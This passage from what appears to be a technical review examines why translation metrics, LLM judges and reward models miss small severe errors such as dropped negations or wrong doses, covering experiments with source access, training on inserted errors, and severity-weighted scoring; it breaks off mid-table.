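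When a negation made the original answer wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Six open models did so in 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. In the remaining cases, the models repeated their original answer, and they did this more often when they had been more confident in it.

The researchers then traced the effect of the negation inside four of the open models. It weakened the retrieval of the original answer and strengthened a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for a question about capitals. In failed cases the same changes occurred but were too small. One component of Gemma 3 12B determines how much the model draws on the words that identify the answer. The share of attention on those words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original one.

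This agrees with the evidence from embeddings, since the model registers the "not" but gives it too little weight. But Yoon and colleagues tested how models answer questions, which is a different task from judging. A judge doesn't have to come up with an alternative to New Delhi, and it often has a text that contradicts the error. People also rarely ask what is not the capital of a country.

The study gives some reason to separate the two abilities, because a model that often repeats an answer can evidently still recognise the repetition. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to grade the answers, and in a sample of about 100 decisions on whether an answer had been repeated, it agreed with the majority of three people 98% of the time. However, the grader only had to compare two answers, which is easier than checking a translation.

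### Missing information

Some errors can't be detected from the output alone. "Take 250 mg of hydralazine twice a day" is a correct translation if the doctor wrote 250 and a dangerous one if the doctor wrote 25. An evaluator that receives only the English has the same input in both cases, so even a more capable one can't tell them apart. At best, it can estimate which case is more likely based on usual doses.

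*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026 by Nitish Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho, measures how much it matters whether a judge sees the source or other material that a text has to respect. Using seven public datasets, they kept the judge and its instructions the same and gave this material to the "informed" judge but not to the "blind" one.

In one case, someone asked an AI system how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information to answer. A judge that could not see the passages found nothing wrong with this cautious reply in three attempts. When given the passages, the judge pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot.

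The clearest result comes from a test by Kumar and colleagues on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims cleared, so chance is 0.5. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but using it did not make up for the missing document, since even the lowest score with the document was far above the highest without it.

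Showing the judge the source did not always raise recall. On news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. Giving it the article cut false alarms to 31%, but recall fell by about 8 percentage points. In translations from English, adding the source lowered recall by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the source shifted the judge's focus to the transfer of meaning in a language it handles less well. For translation, the argument for showing the source therefore depends more on the nature of the errors than on this experiment.

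#### How much of the source, and in what form

On 166 answers to questions, the judge caught nearly as many errors when the researchers gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the material. Recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 for the full source. However, false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the researchers' target. A hospital also couldn't rely on this method to find omissions such as a missing allergy, because an omission leaves no claim to match with the source.

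Giving the judge more material sometimes made it less accurate. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged sentences that the article supported but the reference did not mention. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer. It may therefore be more useful for checking doses, which have one right value, than for checking summaries, which can be good in many ways.

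A source can also help an evaluator that doesn't use a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built one from a small entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another. Their program builds a graph of the requirements, source sentences and claims, links those that support or conflict with each other, and looks for patterns that indicate an error. On 390 answers based on source documents, it reached a recall of 0.927 with 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 0.915 and 7.5 for the informed Gemini judge.

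The graph failed when texts paraphrased their source. On one set of summaries, it flagged 96% of the faulty ones but also 92% of the correct ones. It may suit tightly worded text, but it could easily flag a clumsy but accurate paraphrase of a prescription.

#### When a system acts on blind advice

Missing information does more damage when a system revises its text to satisfy the judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this on instructions with checkable requirements, factual questions, and arithmetic problems. A language model wrote an answer, received feedback, and revised it once. The researchers then scored the answers without a judge. The table gives the share of requirements met or answers correct.

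| Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash or a control | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report of what had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instructions, the blind judge's advice led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331. When only asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The harm also grew with repeated advice, and on a subset of the instructions, three rounds lowered the share met from 85% to 68%.

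The blind judge in this test saw neither the instruction nor its requirements, a harsher condition than in most real set-ups. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the formatting and other checkable requirements, and its advice still caused an 8-percentage-point drop in the share of requirements met. On factual questions, where the judge lacked only the source, its advice did about as much harm as asking for a revision without advice. On arithmetic, asking for a revision without advice was by far the worst option, so the judge's missing information was not the only cause of harm.

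#### How far to trust these results

The researchers used a theory of control systems from the 1950s to make predictions before running most of their experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met the target they had set, and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. The researchers stored the predictions privately, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them.

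These failures weaken the theory more than they weaken the main comparison. Showing the judge the document improved balanced accuracy, measured directly against human labels, in all 11 parts of the claim collection. The findings on the closest 11% of the source and on the graph are less secure, because another language model checked whether the errors the judge reported matched the marked ones.

### What human scores leave out

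An evaluator trained on human ratings can only learn penalties that raters apply, and raters miss many errors. In Popov and colleagues' study, the WMT annotators found only 27% of the severe errors. Anschütz and colleagues trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2017 only, because they found later ratings noisier and saw wrong annotations in them, though they don't report how many.

When raters miss errors, their ratings distort both the training and the validation of evaluators. Suppose, as before, that 1% of texts have a severe error worth 25 points, but raters notice only 27% of these errors. They then deduct an average of 6.75 points per severe error, and an evaluator trained on their ratings with squared error would learn to deduct the same amount. The ratings are also a poor test, because an evaluator that never detects a severe error would correlate with them at 0.99, while one that detects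 every error and deducts the full 25 points would reach only 0.98. With these numbers, the better evaluator would have the higher correlation only if raters noticed about half of the errors or more.

Raters can also see an error but disagree about its meaning. In a paper by Yoon and colleagues, three authors reviewed 240 negated questions. They agreed unanimously on whether the question was grammatical in more than 99% of cases, but on whether the negation reversed the whole question in only 77%. Much of that disagreement was over "never".

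Some rating scales have no clear place for a reversed meaning. Cao points out that the scale for a widely used sentence similarity dataset mainly measures shared topic. On that scale, sentences that are not equivalent but share some details get 0.4, and sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important get 0.6. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" could reasonably get either score. An evaluator trained on such ratings would learn to put a reversed instruction in the middle of the scale rather than at the bottom.

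The MetricX versions trained on marked errors perform better, which is weak evidence that better labels help. None of this evidence measures how often raters overlook a dropped "not" or a wrong digit. It is well established that people make such mistakes, but whether those mistakes cause the evaluators' insensitivity is still largely conjecture.

### Which explanation fits which error

The explanations based on rarity and lenient ratings apply mainly to neural metrics and reward models, which learn from human scores or preferences. They are less likely to explain why a prompted judge misses these errors, since it may not have been trained on such scores. The table gives the explanation that current evidence best supports for each type of error.

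| Error type | Explanation that fits best | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, units, dates and times | In metrics, similar representations and reliance on shared wording; in judges, the lack of a source | Good for numbers, but the studies of embeddings did not test units or dates separately |
| Names, drugs and side of the body | Lack of a source, or too little use of it | Good for names; mostly an inference for drugs and sides |
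| Dropped negation | The model registers the "not" but gives it too little weight | Good for embeddings, indirect for judges |
| Modality, such as "may" changed to "must" | Raters who overlook the change or disagree about its severity | Mostly conjecture |
| Omission | Lack of a source, plus the difficulty of noticing what is absent | Good for judges of clinical notes |

An evaluator can miss a wrong number for more than one reason. A metric may have the source and still give the same score when a digit changes. A capable judge may be able to recognise the difference but have no source to compare against. Giving the judge the source, such as a prescription, would probably fix this, but it would do little for a metric that relies on shared wording.

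A missing source can't fully explain omissions, though, because judges of clinical notes missed most of them even when they had the transcript.

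## Training evaluators on deliberately inserted errors

If an evaluator misses wrong doses because its training data contain too few of them, developers can add more. They take a good text, insert one controlled error, and either give the result a lower score than the original or label it the worse of the two. They mix these examples into the ordinary training data. For example, if a rater gave the correct hydralazine instruction 90 out of 100, a copy with 250 mg might go into the data with a score of 60.

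Researchers should then test the retrained evaluator on both the kinds of error they inserted and other kinds, because the new examples may help with errors they didn't cover or make the evaluator worse at something it could do before. They should also check that its scores still agree with people's on ordinary text, though this check is easy to pass when the errors are rare.

### Wrong numbers and names in COMET

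Amrhein and Sennrich trained COMET on deliberately inserted errors after finding that it barely penalised wrong numbers and names. They took the translations between German and English in WMT's data for 2017 to 2019 and made one random change to each translation that contained a number or a name. They added, deleted or substituted a single digit or letter, or replaced an entire number. This produced about 61,000 altered translations, which they combined with some 640,000 real ones.

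Each altered translation received the human rating of the original minus a fixed penalty. The penalty was 0.2 standard deviations of the ratings in one run, 0.5 in another and 0.8 in a third. COMET predicts scores on the same scale, so a model that had fully learned the largest penalty would deduct about 0.8 for each inserted error. The table gives COMET's average deductions for German-to-English translation, with human translations as references.

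| Change | In the added examples? | Original COMET | Retrained, penalty 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit added | yes | 0.086 | 0.706 |
| Digit substituted | yes | 0.041 | 0.472 |
| Whole number replaced | yes | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| Letter substituted in a name | yes | 0.119 | 0.667 |
| Whole name replaced | no | 0.212 | 0.495 |
| Letter substituted in an ordinary noun | no | 0.410 | 0.614 |
| Whole noun replaced | no | 0.496 | 0.539 |
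| Sentence left in German | no | 0.472 | 0.234 |

After training on the added examples, COMET lowered its scores much more for every error they contained. But a substituted digit still lowered the score by only about 60% of what the labels called for, and by less than a wrong letter in an ordinary noun did. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers so similarly that further training can't easily separate them.

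The results for errors outside the added examples are mixed. The penalty for replacing a whole name more than doubled, which suggests that the model had learned something general about names. But the penalty for a wrong letter in a noun rose by 50%, while the penalty for a completely wrong noun hardly rose, and the same happened from English to German. Since random letters in names usually produce misspellings, the model had probably learned in part to penalise misspelt words, which is less useful.

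Retraining also did some damage, because the evaluator now deducted half as much for a sentence left entirely in German as for a single wrong digit. The penalty probably caused this, since the deduction for an untranslated sentence fell from 0.690 with a penalty of 0.2 to 0.409 with 0.5 and 0.234 with 0.8.

It matters more whether the retrained model rejects wrong numbers that a translation system produced. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich again used COMET to choose among 100 sampled translations of each sentence. With the largest penalty, the F1 score for matching numbers rose from 90.34 to 92.65 for German-to-English translation, and from 89.14 to 90.17 for English-to-German. That closed about two thirds of the gap to the best string-matching metric for translation into English, but only a quarter of it for translation into German. For people's names, F1 rose by 1 point into English and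 6 into German.

These gains are modest for a model that had become eleven times as sensitive to a substituted digit, perhaps partly because rough machine samples again served as the references. Even so, the model looked much better when judged by its deductions for inserted errors than by its choice among real translations.

The correlation with human scores for whole translation systems hardly changed, moving by no more than 0.006 on average over 18 translation directions, although for English–Russian it fell from 0.925 to 0.863 with the smallest penalty. The gap in sensitivity between nouns and numbers or names was narrowest when altered translations made up about 10% of the data. It widened with larger shares, which left the model with fewer correct translations for contrast.

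### Negations in BLEURT

Anschütz and colleagues used the same approach to make BLEURT more sensitive to negations. They wrote a program that analyses a sentence's grammar and reverses its meaning. If the sentence has a negation, the program removes it and adjusts the verb, so "I didn't know what to do" becomes "I knew what to do". Otherwise it adds one, so "I will be there" becomes "I won't be there". The program works only on verbs.

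The program produced only about 2,100 of the negated sentences in the resulting dataset, CANNOT. Almost 15,000 came from a collection of Wikipedia claims paired with false versions, which often used a negation or an antonym. The researchers kept only the false versions that closely resembled the true claim. They then used a language model to paraphrase every original sentence, so that half of the pairs preserved the original meaning. They scored negated sentences 0 and paraphrases 1. After adding about 9,300 human-rated translations from WMT, they trained a very small version of BLEURT on the combined data to produce NegBLEURT.

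NegBLEURT was tested on DEMETR, whose negations came from other researchers. The last two columns of the table show the results when NegBLEURT was trained without one of its data sources. Higher numbers mean greater sensitivity to the error.

| Alteration | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | Without Wikipedia claims | Without the program's negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
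| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

NegBLEURT reacted six times as strongly as BLEURT-20 to negation, but it also reacted more strongly to bad translations in general (1.64 against 0.81 for an unrelated sentence). As a share of the reaction to an unrelated sentence, the reaction to negation rose from 19% for BLEURT-20 to 57% for NegBLEURT, and the reaction to antonyms rose from 11% to 23%. The reaction to errors in names and numbers didn't improve on this measure. The gain on antonyms doesn't really show that NegBLEURT learned to detect an unseen error, because many of the Wikipedia claims contained antonyms, and the gain vanished when the researchers left those claims out.

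Anschütz and colleagues conclude that NegBLEURT preserves or improves the detection of other errors. In the table, however, it is worse than BLEURT-20 at detecting shuffled words and wrong gender. The training may not be the cause, because BLEURT-20 is a different and much larger model than the one they retrained. On another benchmark, NegBLEURT did about as well as its base model on errors other than negation, and it failed to detect swapped words there too.

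The sentence-similarity model MPNet gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers tested it before and after training on the same data. Its average score rose from 65.1 to 70.8 on classification tasks but fell from 43.1 to 36.1 on text-retrieval tasks.

The comparison between sources is also noisy. Leaving out one source with 281 training pairs lowered the reaction to negation from 0.93 to 0.74, and leaving out another with 399 raised it to 1.02. These changes are probably too large to be explained by so few pairs among more than 60,000.

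### Other mixtures of errors

Two further experiments compare the same metric trained with and without inserted errors. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) trained COMET on WMT ratings alone and then on a mixture in which SMAUG had altered 40% of the data. SMAUG, which also supplied a challenge set, inserts errors with the help of a language model. Glushkova and colleagues used it only to insert wrong numbers and names.

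Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (*MetricX-24*, 2024) added much cruder failures, including empty translations, gibberish, unrelated sentences and translations with a large part missing. They labelled each with an MQM penalty, from 1 point for missing final punctuation to 25 for an unrelated sentence. None of their examples reverses a negation or changes a number or a name.

The table gives pairwise accuracy with and without the added examples.

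| Metric | Error in the test | In the added examples? | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Mistranslation (ACES) | partly | 59% | 63% |
| COMET | Added content (ACES) | no | 67% | 76% |
| COMET | Antonyms and other real-world knowledge (ACES) | no | 60% | 60% |
| COMET | Text left untranslated (ACES) | no | 85% | 79% |
| COMET | Critical errors (DEMETR) | partly | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| MetricX-24 | Unrelated sentence | yes | 81% | 99% |
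| MetricX-24 | Large part missing | yes | 69% | 96% |
| MetricX-24 | Missing end punctuation | yes | 84% | 85% |
| MetricX-24 | Whole translation repeated | no | 88% | 94% |

COMET's overall ACES-Score rose from 9.8 to 11.7. Some of the improvement was on errors that SMAUG had not inserted, especially added content. But COMET also penalized untranslated text less than before, as it had in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment. Both groups had trained it on wrong numbers and names. An untranslated sentence usually has the right numbers and names, so a metric that gives these more weight may penalize it less.

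Training on inserted errors barely changed the average correlation with human judgments, which went from 0.321 to 0.322. For English to German, however, the correlation fell in all four kinds of text that Glushkova and colleagues tested, including from 0.361 to 0.330 on news. They also tried marking for COMET the words of the translation that differed from the reference, without inserting any errors. This raised the average correlation to 0.334 but the ACES-Score only to 10.3.

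MetricX-24 needed far fewer synthetic examples. Juraska and colleagues used about one of each kind per 100 ratings in the first stage of training and one per 5,000 in the second. Segment-level agreement with human ratings rose slightly for English–German and fell slightly for Chinese–English. The researchers ran each version only once, so these changes could be due to chance.

The explanation given for the failure on punctuation applies to any inserted error. Each training example was a human reference with its final punctuation mark deleted, and it was labeled with a 1-point error on the assumption that the reference was otherwise perfect. Some references weren't, so the label was too lenient, and the examples may have taught the metric the opposite of what was intended. A label for an inserted wrong dose would also be too lenient if the sentence around it was already bad.

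A year later, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, moved MetricX to a newer language model and kept a small share of the same synthetic examples. The newer metric therefore still learned nothing specific from inserted errors about a dropped "not" or an extra zero. They report no run without the synthetic examples.

#### XCOMET

*xCOMET* (2023) reports much better results on small errors. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues added unrelated sentences, repeated phrases and all of DEMETR to XCOMET's training data. They then used SMAUG to insert errors into translations in which the metric had found nothing wrong. The table shows the share of these errors that XCOMET-XL missed completely.

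| Inserted error | Chinese to English | Hebrew to English |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Wrong number | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong name | 3.7% | 9.8% |

Each of these errors was the only one in its sentence. The same metric did much worse on ACES, where the wrong translation is often compared with a paraphrase. It's also unclear how much the added data helped. Guerreiro and colleagues say only that it's a plausible hypothesis that the data helped, and they report no version trained without it. XCOMET is also much larger than the earlier COMET models, which may explain some of the improvement.

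#### Mistakes borrowed from similar sentences

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *SESCORE2*, went further and trained a metric without any human ratings. Their method makes a faulty sentence in four steps:

1. Take a sentence from a collection of translations and find up to 128 similar sentences.
2. Pick one of these at random and list the insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the original into it.
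3. Apply up to five of these changes to the original.
4. Deduct 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

The program uses language models to set each error's severity. For a replacement, it hides the new word and uses a model to estimate how likely that word is, given the source and the rest of the sentence. If the source is "I like dogs" and the new word is "cats", the probability should be low, and anything below 10% counts as major. For a deletion, the program measures how distinctive the deleted words are. A deleted "not" might therefore count as minor, even though it can reverse a sentence's meaning, because it is one of the most common words in English.

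Training on realistic mistakes, made with words borrowed from similar sentences, more than doubled the metric's correlation with human scores compared with training on random insertions and replacements. The severity labels raised the correlation by another 7% on news and 18% on TED talks. Xu and colleagues did not test error types separately, so the effect on wrong numbers or negations is unknown.

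Further training on human ratings of news translations raised the correlation on news from 0.287 to 0.312 but lowered it on TED talks from 0.265 to 0.229.

### Reward models trained on edited answers

For a reward model, the edited answer becomes the loser in a preference pair. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learned to prefer the better version.

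They also paired answers, including the rewritten ones, with an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie. If the question is about pruning roses, an answer with 25 mg of hydralazine is no more useful than one with 250 mg, so training pushes the two scores together. A model that relied on length or style alone would still score one answer higher and be penalized for it.

Average accuracy on the original RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, with gains of 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These categories are too broad to show whether the model became better at catching a single wrong fact.

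Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, inserted no errors at all. They made harmless edits to the preferred answer in each pair, such as removing its formatting or wordiness, and measured how much its lead over the rejected answer changed. If the lead depended heavily on presentation, the pair counted for less in training:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the lead, plus an extra penalty for edits that make the preferred answer score below the other one. If removing the headings cuts the lead from 1.2 points to 0.7, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much. The program recalculates s throughout training because the model's tendencies change. Calculating s only once, before training, gave worse results than using no weighting.

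The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench. The chat part is the one with inserted factual errors.

| Reward model | Training | Chat prompts | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 65.5% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | weighted | 71.2% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 68.1% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | weighted | 72.1% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

The models improved on chat prompts without special training on factual errors, which suggests that reward models miss wrong facts partly because they respond to style. But when the wrong answer was more elaborate, the smaller model improved only from below chance to chance.

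### The error or the marks of the edit?

The main objection to this training is that inserting an error often leaves signs unrelated to its meaning. A random letter makes a misspelling, and a random digit can turn the year 1970 into 9970. Anschütz and colleagues' program leaves "yet" in place when it removes a "not", which gives "I have yet been there". A language model prompted to add an error to an answer may write the altered part in a slightly different style. An evaluator that had learned to spot these signs would do very well on a test made with the same tool, but could still accept a fluent translation that gives ten times the correct dose.

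Some of the results fit this objection. The retrained COMET penalised misspelt nouns more heavily, but its penalty for wrong nouns hardly increased. MetricX-24's accuracies of 96% and 99% don't rule the objection out, because its developers made the test examples in the same way as the training examples.

Other results, however, show that NegBLEURT and COMET learned at least something about the errors themselves. NegBLEURT detected negations that other researchers had inserted, even when it had not been trained on any sentences from its developers' own program. COMET became more sensitive to replaced names after training only on names with altered letters.

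One alternative is to train on errors that were not deliberately inserted. *CECOR* (2026) trains a model to correct false claims instead of scoring them, starting with synthetic errors and then adding false claims from fact-checking collections. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) argues that general editing rules ignore which examples a particular reward model gets wrong, and uses the model's own scores to guide the search for those examples.

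It might also be enough for reward models' scores on instructed and natural errors to correlate. Reward models did worse on natural errors, but Malik and colleagues report that scores on the different versions of their test correlated at above 0.85. This supports testing reward models on inserted errors more than it supports training on them, because a model trained on instructed errors can improve on those alone, and the correlation may then no longer hold.

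Developers can also make the signs of an inserted error harder to find. Changing one step in a mathematical solution usually makes it clash with every later step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes avoiding this by recalculating everything after the changed step. If 25 mg twice a day becomes 35 mg twice a day, the daily total becomes 70 mg instead of staying at 50 mg. The rest of the solution is then consistent with the error, so the evaluator has to find the step that went wrong.

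How the training examples are labelled may matter too. *SemOPT* (2026), which trains a reward model to check whether a program matches the problem it should solve, pairs each correct program with several incorrect ones. It argues that a model trained on these comparisons is less likely to fit surface patterns than one trained on programs individually labelled right or wrong. But if one tool wrote all the incorrect programs, traces of that tool would still distinguish them from the correct ones.

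In principle, the best way to keep an evaluator from relying on the marks an editing tool leaves is to add harmless edits made with the same tool, so that those marks no longer predict the label. Srivastava and colleagues' ties partly achieve this, since a rewritten answer loses in one pair and ties in another. CANNOT does this less well because its harmless sentences all come from one paraphrasing model and its negated ones come from elsewhere, so an evaluator could learn to treat the paraphraser's style as a sign of a good text. The proportion of harmless edits also matters. One of Lu and colleagues' radiology models became more tolerant of harmless changes without catching more harmful ones.

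None of the metric studies above fully separates the two explanations. A test that did would vary the error and the tool independently, as in this invented set of comparisons for an evaluator trained on doses that a program had altered:

| Comparison | If the evaluator learned the error | If it learned the program's marks |
|---|---|---|
| The program changes a correct 25 mg to 250 mg | edited text scores lower | edited text scores lower |
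| The program changes 25 mg to 0.025 g, the same dose | no difference | edited text scores lower |
| A translation system wrote 250 mg by mistake, and a translator corrects it | corrected text scores higher | no difference |
| The system wrote 250 mg by mistake, and the program corrects it | edited text scores higher | edited text scores lower |

Most published tests make only the first comparison, where both explanations predict the same result. The last comparison is the most informative because the two explanations predict opposite results. It would also work for negation, since Anschütz and colleagues' program can restore a "not" that a translation system dropped. Researchers would need to run the evaluator before and after the extra training, because it may already give lower scores to text with an unusual unit, as in 0.025 g.

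Real errors may be easy to collect. Tang and colleagues found that small open models still mistranslate some types of number fairly often, and these errors were not inserted by an editing tool.

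## Scoring errors by how much harm they do

An evaluator that has learned to notice a wrong dose still needs a rule for how many points to deduct. In MQM, fixed severity weights turn the errors that people mark into a score. The usual weights are 25 points for a non-translation (a text so far from the source that marking single errors makes no sense), 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A higher total means a worse translation. Applied to the hydralazine instruction, the weights would probably work like this:

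| Translation | Likely label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated or unintelligible text | non-translation | 25 |
| "Do take the next dose if you feel dizzy" | major | 5 |
| "Do not accept the next dose if you feel dizzy" | major | 5 |
| "Two times in the day" for "twice a day" | minor | 1 |
| Final full stop missing | minor punctuation | 0.1 |

The penalty for the reversed warning is no larger than the penalty for the odd verb, which most patients would understand. Five clumsy phrases together receive the same penalty as either error. *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022) lists "critical" as a third severity label in that year's MQM data, but the usual weights don't include a separate weight for it, so campaigns have counted critical errors as major. The ACES-Score has no separate weight for critical errors either. WMT (2026) asks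 entrants in the 2026 competition to label each error they find only as major or minor.

Annotators can also understate an error's harm before any weight is applied. Three of the WMT collections with errors marked in the references have a separate category for wrong names. In one of them, Kim and colleagues found that annotators had labelled only 19% of the wrong names as major errors. Many of the others may have been harmless spelling variants, but any harmful ones received a penalty of only one point.

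### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose two translation systems each produce 1,000 outputs, and no output has more than one error. System A makes 200 minor errors. System B makes 50 minor errors and 5 critical ones, such as reversed warnings. If a minor error costs 1 point and a critical one costs w points, A loses 200 points and B loses 50 + 5w. The totals are equal when

w = (200 − 50) / 5 = 30

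B wins at any lower weight and A wins at any higher one. The table adds three rules that don't use weights.

| Rule | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, critical error costs 5 | 200 | 75 | B |
| Weighted sum, critical error costs 25 | 200 | 175 | B |
| Weighted sum, critical error costs 30 | 200 | 200 | tie |
| Weighted sum, critical error costs 100 | 200 | 550 | A |
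| Number of critical errors | 0 | 5 | A |
| Outputs that fail because of a critical error | 0 | 5 | A |
| Outputs with an error of any kind | 200 | 55 | B |

B wins easily under the ordinary MQM weights, and it would still win if each reversed warning carried the same penalty as a complete non-translation. A developer who chooses B on this basis accepts, perhaps without noticing, that one reversed warning is less bad than 30 clumsy phrases in other people's instructions.

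Counting only critical errors removes that trade, but it ignores all other errors. A could make 2,000 minor errors instead of 200 and the count would still favour it. Failing any output with a critical error gives the same result here, but the two rules would differ if B's five critical errors had all occurred in one leaflet. The count would still be 5, but only one output would fail. The pass-or-fail rule suits a decision about releasing a particular text, because the quality of other leaflets doesn't help a patient whose own leaflet has a critical error. A weighted sum suits a comparison between systems that rarely make critical errors. A developer can also compare critical errors first and use the weighted sum only when the systems are about level.

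### Critical errors as a task of their own

WMT tried the pass-or-fail approach in 2021, when it introduced a task in which evaluators had to decide whether a translation contained a critical error. The organisers counted an error as critical if the system mistranslated, invented or left out critical content. Few teams took part. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a later collection of English–German translations for the same purpose, describes the WMT material as narrow in subject and noisily labelled.

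For the 2022 task, Zerva and colleagues took news commentary and used SMAUG to insert errors, which people then checked in the test set. The errors were additions, deletions, wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed negations. The English–German part had no reversed negations because SMAUG could reverse meaning only in English output. About 5% of the translations contained an error, to reflect how rare such errors are. The test set had 500 sentences for each language pair.

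Teams could enter evaluators trained on SMAUG's errors or only on ordinary quality scores. The organisers scored both kinds with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance.

| Evaluator | Trained on inserted errors? | English–German | Portuguese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU X Upstage | yes | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| Organisers' baseline | yes | 0.855 | 0.934 |
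| aiXplain | yes | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 0.564 | 0.721 |
| COMET-QE, organisers' baseline | no | 0.074 | −0.001 |

The organisers flagged as many sentences as there were errors, so these figures can be converted into recall. If 5% of sentences had an error, recall is 0.05 + 0.95 × MCC, which means COMETKiwi found about 59% of the English–German errors and 73% of the Portuguese–English ones. Each test had only about 25 errors, so missing one more lowers recall by about 4 percentage points.

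Zerva and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results to patterns in the inserted errors, which a model can learn from enough examples. They consider training on quality scores alone the more realistic test. aiXplain's system was an exception. Its decision trees relied on COMET-QE's score and on features such as sentence length and parts of speech. The inserted errors hardly affected those features, so training on thousands of examples didn't help. COMET-QE itself had learned from MQM scores, which shows that severity weights in the training data do not guarantee that a metric will notice severe errors.

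*How Small Can You Go?* (2025) later reduced the computation needed for the task by training a version of Gemma 3 with only a billion parameters, which reached an MCC of 0.77 on SynCED-EnDe. That dataset is balanced between sound and faulty translations, which makes a high MCC easier to reach. For example, a model that catches 88.5% of errors and wrongly flags 11.5% of sound translations would have an MCC of 0.77 on balanced data. If only 5% of translations had an error, its MCC would be about 0.47, and about seven in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

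WMT's 2026 task on error-free segments does not take harm into account. WMT counts a segment as error-free if annotators gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no error in it, not even one of style, register or local convention. Entrants may not use a reference, and WMT ranks them by MCC, with precision and recall as secondary measures. In the example above, B would have 945 error-free outputs and A would have 800, so a perfect evaluator for this task would favor B even though it reverses warnings.

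Even so, a text that truly passes such a test is safe to publish, so the strict standard is reasonable for a publisher who can check the rest, though it is difficult to apply. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry that passes a segment only if it finds no errors of fluency, accuracy or consistency. Most evaluators instead return a score, which someone must convert to yes or no. The organisers warn that the cut-off of 85 depends on how people annotated the data, and the 2026 annotators used a new method in which they compared several translations at once. Garland and Berger therefore chose a prompt whose MCC on older data stayed fairly steady as they moved the cut-off, even though its peak MCC was slightly lower than the highest they could have got.

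### CRIMSON: weights for findings and for mistakes about them

Radiology has gone further than translation in tying points to consequences. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, describe a metric that compares a draft chest X-ray report with a radiologist's. A language model, GPT-5.2, lists the abnormal findings in each report and assigns every finding a weight:

- 1 if it is urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs)
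- 0.5 if it would change the patient's care without being urgent, such as a moderate pleural effusion
- 0.25 if it needs no action but is worth recording
- 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age

When both reports mention a finding, the model checks eight attributes, including location, severity and size. A mistake that could alter treatment is significant and carries a penalty of 0.5, while a negligible one carries none. Naming the wrong lung is significant, but writing "tiny" for "small" is negligible. For lung nodules under 6 mm, a size discrepancy is significant if it exceeds 2 mm, and for larger nodules it must exceed 4 mm. A 3 mm error is therefore significant for a 5 mm nodule but not for a 10 mm one.

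A finding of weight w with attribute penalties E earns w × w/(w + E) points of credit. The score is the total credit, minus the weights of any invented findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the radiologist's report. If the result would be negative, a separate formula keeps it above −1. Here is how some drafts would score if the radiologist had reported a tension pneumothorax and a moderate effusion:

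| Draft report | Score |
|---|---|
| Both findings correct | 1.00 |
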